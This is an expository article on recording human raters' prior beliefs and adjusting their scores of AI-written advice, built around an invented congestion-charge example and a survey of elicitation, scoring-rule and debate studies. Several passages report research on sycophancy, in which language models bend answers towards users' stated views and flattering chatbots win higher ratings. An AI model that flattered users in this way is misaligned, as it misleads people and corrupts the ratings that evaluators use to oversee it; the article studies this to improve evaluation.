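# Recording evaluators' prior beliefs and adjusting their ratings of AI advice

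## Why ratings of AI advice can reflect what the rater already believed

Evaluators tend to score advice higher when it matches what they already believed. Adjusting for prior beliefs means estimating that increase and removing it from the scores, which requires a record of what each evaluator believed before reading the advice. That earlier belief is the evaluator's *prior*, and asking for it in a form that someone can record and analyse is *elicitation*. Psychologists were already measuring the effect of prior beliefs on ratings in the 1970s. It has become a practical problem for AI because language models now write advice on questions where nobody can look up the right answer.

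Evaluators can check a translation or a piece of code against a known standard, and a forecast against what happens. They usually can't do either with advice about a decision. Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to charge drivers for entering the centre. The council will see traffic and shop takings only under the option it chooses, and never the outcome of the other option, which statisticians call the counterfactual. Last year's traffic is a poor substitute because fuel prices and the local economy also change, and other cities that tried a charge may differ from this one in ways that matter. Sound advice can also turn out badly through bad luck. So evaluators ask people to read the advice and score it instead.

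Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, collected ratings of advice on everyday problems of self-discipline. They took 50 posts from a Reddit forum, paired each with two replies from Reddit users and two from OpenAI models, and recruited people who give advice at work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors. These raters scored every reply from 1 to 7 on six statements, including one about whether the reply was likely to be effective. Kumar and colleagues used human raters because they thought automated scoring could miss the perceptions that decide whether people follow advice. They also hid the source of each reply, which stops raters from favouring or penalising a reply because a machine wrote it. But raters still read what the advice recommends, and their own opinions about that can affect their scores.

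### A running example

In this invented example, an AI system writes two memos for a city council. Memo 1 recommends a congestion charge and Memo 2 recommends against it. Six raters score each memo out of 10. Four of them already favoured the charge and two opposed it.

| | Each of the 4 raters who favour the charge | Each of the 2 raters who oppose it | Raw mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo 1 (for the charge) | 8 | 4 | 6.67 |
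| Memo 2 (against the charge) | 5 | 9 | 6.33 |

Memo 1 leads by a third of a point. If the panel were reversed, with two supporters and four opponents who scored exactly as these people did, Memo 2 would win by 7.67 to 5.33. The ranking changes with the make-up of the panel, even though the memos and the raters' habits stay the same.

### The parts of a rating

One way to see what has happened is to write each rating as a sum:

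rating = quality − severity + agreement effect + noise

or, in symbols, *R* = *q* − *s* + *δA* + *e*.

*Quality* (*q*) is a property of the memo and is the same for everyone who reads it. It is the score the memo would get from a rater of average strictness whose prior it neither matches nor opposes. If all the raters share a mistaken idea of what a good memo looks like, *q* includes that mistake.

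*Severity* (*s*) is a rater's tendency to score everything lower than other raters do, which is why it is subtracted. A lenient rater has a negative severity.

The *agreement effect* is the change in a rating caused by agreement between the advice and the rater's prior, with the quality of the advice held fixed. It depends on both the rater and the memo. The *agreement score*, *A*, measures how closely the memo matches that rater's prior, from −1 (opposes it) to +1 (matches it). For a supporter of the charge, Memo 1 has *A* = +1 and Memo 2 has *A* = −1, and for an opponent the signs switch. The multiplier *δ* is the number of points the rating changes per unit of *A*, so a rater scores a memo that matches their prior 2*δ* points higher than an equally good memo that opposes it.

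*Noise* (*e*) is whatever remains, such as the effect of fatigue, a hurried reading, or a 7 that could as easily have been a 6. Unlike the other parts, it tends to average out as ratings accumulate. The agreement effect doesn't average out unless the panel happens to be balanced.

The same six people scored both memos in the example, so their severity cancels when one raw mean is subtracted from the other, but their agreement doesn't. The average *A* is +1/3 for Memo 1, from four raters at +1 and two at −1, and −1/3 for Memo 2. Leaving noise aside, Memo 1's lead of 0.33 therefore equals the difference in quality plus two-thirds of *δ*. If *δ* is more than half a point, Memo 2 is the better memo and the panel's lean has hidden it. The estimate of *δ* from these ratings, given in a later section, is large enough to reverse the order.

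### The rater's belief and the user's stated view

An answer can agree with the user who asked the question or with the rater who later scores it, and people often confuse the two. Suppose a councillor tells the AI system that congestion charges punish low-paid drivers, and then asks whether the city should have one. An answer that recommends against the charge matches the view the *user* stated, but for a *rater* who favours the charge it has *A* = −1. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to bend its answers towards the user, whereas the agreement effect concerns how people score answers. If an evaluator removed every trace of opinion from the councillor's question, the model would have no stated view to agree with, but raters with opinions about traffic would still mark the answer up or down. The two kinds of agreement coincide when the person who asked also does the rating, as when someone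 clicks a thumbs-up in a chat window.

The best-known early evidence on AI ratings concerns the user's beliefs. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied *preference data*, records of which of two responses a rater preferred. They sampled 15,000 pairs from a public dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a logistic regression, which uses the features to estimate the probability that one response wins. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back from the fitting. A single feature changed a response's chance of winning by up to about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness helped too.

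GPT-4 drew these labels from text, so "matches the user" means a match with what the user had written or implied. The analysis doesn't include what the person choosing between the responses believed about the topic. In a smaller experiment, Sharma and colleagues explicitly distinguished the raters from the users who held the misconceptions. They wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions, and for each one showed five crowd-workers a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception and another that corrected it. The workers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Some may have been persuaded by good writing, and others may have already believed the misconception. Without a record of the workers' prior beliefs, we can't tell how many errors came from each cause.

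### Evidence that a rater's own belief raises the score

Most later work on how raters' own beliefs affect their ratings builds on an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979 as *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two fabricated studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one supporting deterrence and one contradicting it. They also varied which method went with which finding, so that a supporter's preference for the study that found deterrence could not simply be a preference for its method. After reading the details and some criticisms, students rated from −8 to 8 how well each study was done and how convincing it was.

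Guess and Coppock (2020) set out those results beside their own replication, which used the same design and wording with 118 people online in 2014. These are the mean ratings of how well each study was done:

| | Study supporting deterrence | Study contradicting deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, 24 supporters of the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 1979, 24 opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| 2014, 50 supporters | 4.02 | 0.78 |
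| 2014, 68 opponents | −0.56 | 2.25 |

Every group rated the study that supported its side higher, by between 1.8 and 3.24 points. The 1979 opponents also show why severity needs its own term. They rated both studies negatively, so their −0.3 for the study they agreed with looks like disapproval unless it is compared with the −2.1 they gave the other.

The 1979 students had unusually firm opinions, and a panel of people with milder views might show a smaller gap. Even so, the gaps of 3 and 5 points out of 10 that I invented for the congestion example are wider, relative to the scale, than any in this table. I chose them to keep the arithmetic simple.

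Lord, Ross and Lepper also concluded that reading mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, but this conclusion has held up less well. Guess and Coppock attribute it to the original study's lack of a control group. When they randomly assigned people to see different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. This criticism doesn't undermine the pattern in the ratings. But a low rating is a poor guide to whether advice has changed anyone's mind, because people can learn from a study they rate poorly.

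Some of the gap comes from how people read. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, worked harder to refute them and then judged them weaker. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found the same pattern with gun control and affirmative action. Participants argued against the case they disagreed with and accepted the one they agreed with without much question. Close reading can find real faults, which is one reason it is sometimes rational to favour arguments one agrees with. A later section discusses this difficulty.

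*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2025) is the most direct comparison of the effects of belief and argument quality. Participants rated how true they thought eight political claims were, then rated one short argument about each. The researchers wrote some arguments with solid evidence and others with flaws such as circular reasoning. Participants rated the well-supported arguments higher, but their prior beliefs affected the ratings more. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) puts the effect of belief at roughly three times that of quality in the first experiment. That ratio depends on how flawed the weak arguments were, and worse ones would have lowered it.

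A check in the third experiment avoids that problem. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of one kind of flawed argument used essentially the same sentences, in a different order and with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning participants rated the left-leaning version higher, and right-leaning participants rated the right-leaning version higher. Because the text was nearly the same, little besides the match between the conclusion and participants' prior beliefs could explain the difference.

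The earlier work also gives some support for adding the agreement effect to quality, as the equation above does. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) report in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* that this work found no sign that the effect of belief differed between good and bad arguments. If the effect did differ, a single *δ* for every memo would be the wrong model.

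### Ratings of AI answers

Experiments with chatbots have similar results, though none isolates agreement as cleanly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 804 people a written dispute in which an online community had judged one party to be in the wrong. Participants took the role of that party and read an AI answer that either endorsed the behaviour or sided with the community. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both experiments, participants rated the endorsing answers about 9% higher for quality, by 0.64 points in the first and 0.46 in the second on a seven-point scale. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* covers three experiments and 2,405 participants. In all these experiments the rater is the user or plays the user,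 so the effect of flattering the user can't be separated from the effect of agreeing with the rater.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people across three experiments stated their position on an issue such as gun control, and how certain they were of it, before talking with a chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that some chatbots were instructed to affirm the participant's view and others to question it. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. An evaluator who asks raters whether a memo is "balanced" should therefore expect their answers to depend partly on whether they agree with it. Existing attitudes can also affect how people judge the adviser. *Seeing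 the same evidence differently*, published in *Political Psychology* in June 2026, describes people judging policy experts and their evidence by how well they fit existing attitudes.

In Rathje's third experiment, which separated validation from facts, people's enjoyment came mainly from validation, while their attitudes shifted mainly because they heard one side's facts. A council memo contains little personal validation, so the effect may not be the same size there as in friendly chat.

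The ratings in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) may also reflect what the raters already believed. Naveed and Fain recorded the opinions and confidence of 200 people on three policy topics, then randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of a chatbot. People rated the version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement 0.71 to 0.81 points lower than the other three for respect and 0.47 to 0.64 points lower for satisfaction, on five-point scales. In a separate test where a simulated user pushed back, that version kept to correct answers best, with 81.9% accuracy against 59.6% for the chatbot with no special instructions. But the instructions changed both its manner and its opinions, and Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell which people disliked. Versions told to flatter did no better than the ordinary chatbot, which already agreed with users most of the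 time.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 people in the United States the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in most of them, and that Republicans saw a stronger one. When the researchers prompted models to take a neutral stance, people rated the answers higher in quality and trusted them more. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that raters only want to hear their own opinions. The finding is of limited use to the council, though, because a memo that has to recommend for or against a charge cannot stay neutral.

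A rater's party is also only a rough guide to their prior beliefs. A Republican may like a congestion charge because it puts a price on scarce road space, and a Democrat may oppose it because of what it costs a cleaner who drives to work. To know which raters already agreed with a memo about the charge, someone has to ask them what they think of the charge.

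## How to record raters' beliefs before they see the advice

An evaluator can ask for a rater's opinion of the congestion charge in several ways, and the choice of question limits what the evaluator can learn from the agreement score. The five kinds of question below use wording invented for the council's case.

| What to ask for | Example | What the answer gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
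| Position | Should the city introduce the proposed charge? Yes or no | Which side the rater is on | How strongly the rater holds the view |
| Probability | How likely is it that the city would be better off in five years with the charge than without it? | Side and strength in one number | Whether a 50% comes from long study or no thought |
| Confidence | How sure are you of that answer, from 0 to 100? | The strength of a yes or no, or the firmness of a probability | The side, unless the rater also states a position |
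| General outlook | Should governments discourage driving? | One answer that bears on many memos | The rater's view of this proposal |
| Reasons | What is your main reason? | A clue to whether the rater has relevant knowledge | A number, until someone reads and codes the text |

### Matching the question to the advice

The question should name the same option as the memo, because a rater can favour congestion charges in general and still oppose a zone that includes the hospital.

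Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured how often people's general and specific beliefs match on ten scientific and technical topics that few non-specialists follow. Each participant first picked one of two opposing statements about a topic, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The participant then picked one of two statements about a narrower point, such as what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Although the statements were written so that a general belief would make one of the narrower ones more plausible, the two answers matched only about 67% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. Inferring the specific belief from the general one would therefore have been wrong about a third of the time. The match may be closer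 on subjects that people have argued about for years, but a council can avoid the problem by asking raters about its own proposal.

Two raters can also hold the same position for different reasons. One supporter of the charge may have managed a bus depot and seen congestion disrupt timetables, while another may just dislike cars. Both would answer yes to a yes-or-no question, but the depot manager's belief is more likely to rest on knowledge, which matters when an evaluator decides how much to adjust each rating.

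Asking raters how confident they are can distinguish a considered 50% from a 50% given for lack of an opinion. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) first asked people for a probability, then asked how confident they were that it lay within three percentage points of the correct figure. For a congestion charge there is no correct figure, so an evaluator would have to ask more loosely how much new information it would take to change the rater's mind.

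Some answers don't reflect a firm belief. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, where they recorded the priors of four AI models on 300 moral and political questions. They asked each model each question five times, took the most common answer, and then reworded the question to see whether the answer changed. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. People remember their recent answers, so asking them the same question again right away reveals little about how firm their beliefs are. Asking a reworded version later in the session is a better check, though it lengthens the task.

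### Scales and probabilities

A probability only makes sense for a statement that could be true or false. If an evaluator asks how likely it is that the charge is "a good idea", two raters can both say 70% and mean different things. The wording in the table is more precise, although raters may still disagree about what counts as better off. When the dispute is mainly about values, such as whether it is fair to charge low-paid drivers, a scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favour" works better.

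People can state probabilities quickly if the screen is simple. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, July 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 people in the United States each judged 160 photographs of faces. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information people receive.) For each photograph, participants moved a slider to show how likely the person was to be over 21. An AI system then gave its prediction, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their figure. The slider had no preset position, because a handle that starts at 50% can pull answers towards 50%. This is an example of *anchoring*, in which a number people have already seen affects a later judgment. The median participant took four seconds to state a prior. Answers covered the whole scale and didn't cluster at 25%, 50% and 75%.

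The results are a reason to record how strong a prior is. When the AI system contradicted a prior of at least 90% or at most 10%, people moved 20 to 29 percentage points towards its recommendation on average. When it contradicted a prior within ten points of 50%, they moved about 8 points. A yes-or-no question would have put priors of 85% and 55% in the same group. However, the experiment measured changes in belief, and ratings of advice may not follow the same pattern.

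Kovach and colleagues point out that their "prior" was a prior only in relation to the recommendation, because participants had already seen the photograph. Raters of the council's memos may likewise have already read the city's traffic figures. The evaluator needs to know what raters believe just before they open the memo, but asking them then may change their ratings. The next section discusses this problem.

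### Paying for honest answers

Raters may answer carelessly, or give the answer that sounds respectable. Economists often try to prevent this with a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which people expect to earn most by reporting the probability they really believe. The best known is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event it is a penalty:

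penalty = (*p* − *x*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

To see why honesty pays, suppose someone really believes the probability is *b* but reports *p*. The penalty they expect is

*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*² = (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The report affects only the term (*p* − *b*)², which is zero when the report equals the belief.

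If an experimenter bases payment on the penalty, cautious people may still move their reports towards 50%, because that narrows the gap between the possible payouts. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), this quadratic payment works only for people who don't mind risk. The *binarized* scoring rule avoids the problem by varying the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount paid. Both rules assume that money is worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens.

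Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule with a prize of $8. They selected one of two urns, red or blue, at random and told participants the probability that it was red. Participants only had to report that probability back. The table shows the payment for someone who knows the probability of red is 80%. The last column is the overall chance of winning, calculated from the other two.

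| Reported probability of red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When participants could see figures like these for each report they considered, 41.5% of their reports were false. Danz and colleagues told another group only that honest reports would give them the best chance of winning, and 21.7% of that group's reports were false. The gap was wider when the true probability wasn't 50%. In those cases, 52.8% of reports were false with the figures and 20.3% without them. False reports from participants who could see the figures also tended towards 50%. The payment table may explain why. Saying 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, but raises the chance by 15 points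 if the urn turns out to be blue. One participant wrote that a report of 50% secured a 75% chance of the prize whatever happened.

This distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, using the binarized rule to ask people how well they thought they had done. When participants weren't shown the payment details, the researchers replicated the original findings that men were more overconfident than women and that this helped explain why more men chose to compete. When participants were shown the details, the measured gap in confidence disappeared. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded in a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

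If a rater of the council's memos reported a belief of 70% instead of 80%, the agreement score would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Such errors in the recorded priors carry over into the correction, as the section on regression explains. To reduce them, Kovach and colleagues used the binarized rule, told participants that honest reports would maximise their chance of a $6 bonus, and offered the formula only after the experiment.

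Paying people to report their beliefs can also distort the main task. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) analyses which questions experimenters can pay for without giving people a reason to change their main decision. Suppose someone is paid for choosing the right answer from several, and is then paid again according to how accurately they predict whether their answer is right. They could secure the second payment by choosing an answer they know is wrong and saying so. Paying raters to predict their own scores would create a similar problem, because they could score the memo to match their predictions.

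### When the question never resolves

An evaluator can't apply a scoring rule without knowing the outcome, *x*. Kovach and colleagues knew the age of everyone in their photographs, and Danz and colleagues knew which urn they had selected. The council will never have a known answer like these, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for a rater's belief about the charge. An evaluator could pay raters according to their scores on related questions that do have answers, such as how much traffic fell in another city after its first year with a charge. That would show whether raters use probabilities sensibly, but it wouldn't reward them for answering honestly about the council's proposal.

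Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, offers a payment rule that needs no outcome. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be in the group. An answer earns a high score if it turns out more common than the group predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is an average (the geometric mean) of all the raters' predictions, and raters earn a separate reward for predicting accurately. In a hypothetical panel of 100 raters, 40% favour the charge but the average prediction was 30%, so supporters score ln(0.40 ÷ 0.30) = 0.29. If the other 60% oppose it and the average prediction was 70%, opponents score ln(0.60 ÷ 0.70) = −0.15.

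The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A supporter of the charge will usually expect more support than an opponent does, and so will expect the panel to underestimate that support. To the supporter, "favour" is therefore the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. Prelec shows that honest answers give the highest expected score even to people who think they are in a minority.

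That result depends on strong assumptions. *Collective Revelation*, a paper on a related payment method, explains that proofs of this type treat each person's opinion as an independent draw from a distribution that everyone knows. Supporters and opponents who live in different districts of a city and read different news may disagree about that distribution as much as about the charge. A panel of six is also far too small, because one rater's answer changes the share choosing that answer by 17 percentage points.

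The truth serum has worked on simpler questions. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and invented a third of the items. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise invented items, and people paid according to their scores made fewer such claims. Pretending to know a brand is a much simpler lie than hiding a political opinion, so I expect a smaller benefit here. For a small panel, a clear question with ordinary payment for the rater's time is probably the better choice.

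### Turning the answers into an agreement score

With two options, the agreement score follows directly from a probability. Let *p* be the rater's probability, before reading, that the recommended option is the better one. Then

*A* = 2*p* − 1.

A rater who gives the charge a probability of 0.8 has *A* = 2(0.8) − 1 = 0.6 for Memo 1, which recommends the charge. Memo 2 recommends against it, and the rater gives that option a probability of 0.2, so *A* = −0.6. A probability of 0.5 gives *A* = 0 for both memos. A yes-or-no question produces only the +1 and −1 used in the running example, so a hesitant supporter gets the same value as a certain one.

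Other kinds of answer need their own conversion. On a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favour", the evaluator can subtract 4 and divide by 3, so a 6 for Memo 1 becomes 0.67. A verdict with a confidence figure is harder to convert because the figure can be read in more than one way. Suppose a rater says "yes" with confidence 60. If 0 means a pure guess and 100 means certainty, then *A* = 0.6, but if 60 means a 60% chance of being right, then *A* = 2(0.6) − 1 = 0.2. The evaluator has to label the ends of the scale clearly before anyone uses it, because the data won't show which meaning raters had in mind.

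Advice often covers more than two options. Suppose the council can also choose a parking levy, and a rater gives the charge a probability of 0.5, the levy 0.3 and no change 0.2. The charge is this rater's favourite, yet 2*p* − 1 is zero. One solution is to subtract the highest probability among the other options from *p*, which gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. With only two options, this equals 2*p* − 1.

The formula also treats each step along the scale as equal, so a move from 0.5 to 0.6 counts as much as a move from 0.9 to 1, though the two may not affect ratings equally. Evaluators should keep the original answers as well as *A* so that they can test other conversions.

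Someone other than the raters also has to decide what the memo recommends. That is easy for the two memos in the running example, but real advice may suggest a six-month trial, or support a charge only if bus services improve first. Raters' own beliefs can affect how they read the memo, much as party affected how much slant people saw in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. If raters decided the memo's position, their beliefs would also affect the measure of agreement.

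So at least two people who won't rate the memos should read them and code their positions, without seeing the raters' priors or scores. They can use a number *c* from −1 (firmly against the charge) to +1 (firmly for it), and the agreement score becomes

*A* = *c*(2*p* − 1),

where *p* is now always the rater's probability that the charge is better. If the coders give a memo that recommends a trial a *c* of 0.5, the rater at 0.8 has *A* = 0.3. Where coders disagree, they should settle the number before anyone analyses the ratings. The evaluator may also find that some memos take no clear position, in which case *c* = 0 and no rater's prior counts as agreement.

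### Two experiments that recorded priors

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recorded beliefs at two levels in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They tested whether people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems or after a consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a position the experimenters assigned.

The researchers first surveyed 650 people in the United States about themselves, their politics and the virus. The survey took a median of 9.5 minutes and cost just under $2,000 in payments and fees. They shortlisted 158 respondents and then chose 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. They used an AI model to match up to 15 claims per judge to survey questions that judge had answered.

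In every session, the judge read a claim, decided whether it was true or false, and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100. After three rounds of argument, in which the judge could ask questions, the judge gave a second verdict, a second confidence rating and a written explanation. After discarding incomplete and hurried sessions, Rahman and colleagues had 448 consultancy and 448 debate sessions.

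Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the consultancies. The comparison is confounded because the debates came later and used only 51 of the 68 judges, chosen for their thoughtful engagement in the consultancies.

Rahman and colleagues also split their results by whether the consultant agreed with the judge's first verdict, and this breakdown is more useful for studying priors. The table, calculated from their accuracy figures, shows the share of sessions in which the judge's final verdict agreed with the consultant.

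| | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant agreed with the first verdict | 89.6% of 135 sessions | 81.1% of 90 sessions |
| Consultant opposed the first verdict | 74.7% of 83 sessions | 50.7% of 140 sessions |

Judges finished on the consultant's side in 86% of sessions when it agreed with them and 60% when it didn't. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but judges still sided with an opposing consultant more often than not, and were more likely to do so when it was right. These figures don't measure an agreement effect as the term is used here, because people who start with a verdict can keep it without thinking well of the argument they have just read. To estimate that effect, Rahman and colleagues would also have had to ask judges to score the consultant's argument.

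The general survey was a poor guide to judges' first verdicts. Before the consultancies, judges with mainstream views were right about 63.4% of claims and sceptics about 59.3%, so the survey alone couldn't have shown which sessions began in agreement. The confidence ratings were also useful. In consultancies, judges who were right at first and gave a confidence of 40 or less switched to the wrong answer 40.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for those at 70 or more. But the scale had the ambiguity described above. Rahman and colleagues compared confidence with the percentage of correct verdicts, as if it were the probability of being right. On that reading, anyone with a confidence of 30 should have given the opposite verdict.

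Carro and colleagues, whose study appeared in October 2026, adopted much of this design but changed three parts. Each of their 507 participants judged only one topic, so an earlier debate couldn't affect a later prior. They asked for the general belief and then the specific one, with a confidence rating from 0 to 100, in the same session as the debate. They also balanced the groups who began with true and false general beliefs, randomly removing responses from the larger group when necessary.

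Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, but confidence rose from 57 to 73. An evaluator who recorded confidence only at the end would have mistaken some of that increase for a strong prior. Carro and colleagues also grouped people by their general beliefs, although a third of those people held a specific belief that didn't match their general one. Evaluators should therefore use the rater's specific answer to calculate agreement with a particular piece of advice.

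### Raters who misstate their prior

Raters may answer differently once they know how the evaluator will use their answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the evaluator subtracts 2 points from a rating for each unit of *A*. A supporter of the charge with a prior of 0.8 has *A* = 0.6 for Memo 1, so the adjustment lowers their rating of Memo 1 by 1.2 points and raises their rating of Memo 2 by 1.2 points. If the supporter falsely claims to be undecided, *A* is zero and neither rating changes, which improves Memo 1's rating relative to Memo 2's by 2.4 points. Claiming to oppose the charge would improve it even more.

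Payment doesn't remove this temptation. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) is a mathematical study of people who are paid under a proper scoring rule but also care how their reports affect the overall result. Under the Brier score, moving a report a small amount *d* from the person's true belief raises the expected penalty by only *d*², while the effect on the result grows in proportion to *d*. A small enough lie therefore always benefits someone who cares about the result at all. In the $8 lottery, saying 70% instead of 80% costs 8 cents on average, which a shopkeeper who fears losing customers to the charge would happily give up.

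Evaluators can make it harder for raters to lie about their priors. They can ask about several proposals at once, so that raters don't know which answer matters, and collect all the priors before anyone learns what the memos recommend. They can also explain that they are checking whether opinions affect scores, without giving the formula. Raters on a second or third panel may have worked it out anyway, and a council that publishes its method should expect some raters to know it.

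### Data-protection law

In the European Union, the answers may also fall under strict legal limits. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits collecting, storing or otherwise processing personal data that reveal someone's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or ethnic origin, unless a listed exception applies. A view on a congestion charge that the council is about to vote on could easily count as a political opinion. Rahman and colleagues' survey in the United States also recorded political stance, religion and ethnicity, all of which Article 9 covers.

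The most obvious exception is explicit consent to one or more specified purposes. But consent must be freely given, and council employees on a panel may feel unable to refuse their employer. Article 9 also allows processing for scientific research or statistics where EU or national law provides for it, with safeguards for the people concerned. A council's lawyers would need to decide whether a routine check of its AI system counts as research.

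The law affects what evaluators should ask. A question about the charge reveals less about a rater than a question about party membership, and it gives a better agreement score. Replacing names with code numbers is a sensible safeguard, but the answers remain personal data as long as someone can link the codes back to the raters. Deleting the original answers and keeping only *A* adds little protection, since anyone who knows what the memo recommends can recover the probability from it. For example, a rater with *A* = 0.6 for Memo 1 gave a probability of 0.8. Raters can withdraw consent at any time, so evaluators need a plan for ratings that no longer have a prior attached.

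## Whether stating a belief first changes the rating that follows

A supporter of the congestion charge who has just recorded a prior of 80% may read the council's memos differently from a supporter who wasn't asked for one. *Reactivity* is a change in a rating caused by asking the rater for a prior. Some reactivity is harmless. For example, if the question makes every rater half a point stricter with both memos, the gap between the memos stays the same. But the question may also change the agreement effect, by making supporters score Memo 1 even higher or by making them take more care to be fair to Memo 2.

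Let *δ*₀ be the agreement effect among raters who were not asked for their priors, and *δ*₁ the effect among raters who stated them. If evaluators ask the whole panel for priors and use its ratings to estimate the effect, they are estimating *δ*₁. This is the right estimate for adjusting that panel's ratings, which include any effect of asking. It can be wrong for ratings from people who were not asked, because the effect for them is *δ*₀.

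Suppose, with invented figures, that *δ*₁ is 2 points and *δ*₀ is 1.6. The evaluator wants to adjust last year's ratings of two similar memos by six councillors, four of whom had voted for a charge and two against. Nobody asked these councillors for a prior before they read the memos, so the adjustment to the gap between the memos should be two-thirds of 1.6, or 1.07 points. Using *δ*₁ would subtract 1.33 points instead, and the extra 0.27 is almost as large as Memo 1's lead in the running example.

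### How the question could change the rating

People who have stated a position often want to appear consistent. A rater who has declared support for the charge may feel that giving the memo against it a 9 would look like wavering, so this wish should make the agreement effect larger. The pressure is probably weaker than when people answer the same question twice, because someone can favour the charge and still think the case against it is well argued.

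The question also reminds raters of their opinion just before they read the memo, which may give that opinion more weight in the score. Psychologists call this *priming*, and it too should make the agreement effect larger. The increase may be small for the two memos in the example, because their recommendations would remind raters of their opinions anyway. It could be larger for a long transport plan that mentions a charge on page 30.

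Priming can also hide differences. Christiani, Kelly and Morgan (2026), in *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments*, consider experiments that test whether people's racial attitudes change how they respond to a message. If blunt questions about race have already primed those attitudes in everyone, including the control group, the experiment may show too small an effect. Similarly, asking raters about the charge could make them notice a recommendation that a memo barely states, which would narrow the difference between how they treat discreet and blunt memos.

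Raters may also guess what the evaluator is looking for. Someone who suspects a test for bias may mark up the memo they dislike, which shrinks the agreement effect, while someone who thinks the evaluator wants them to defend their side may mark it down. The first reaction becomes more likely if the evaluator explains that the question checks whether opinions affect scores. There is some evidence against such *demand effects*. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* describes studies in which researchers told a random group of participants the hypothesis. These participants believed what they were told, but their behaviour, judgments and attitudes didn't change. However, they were anonymous online volunteers, with less reason to worry about looking biased than a council officer whose manager may see the scores.

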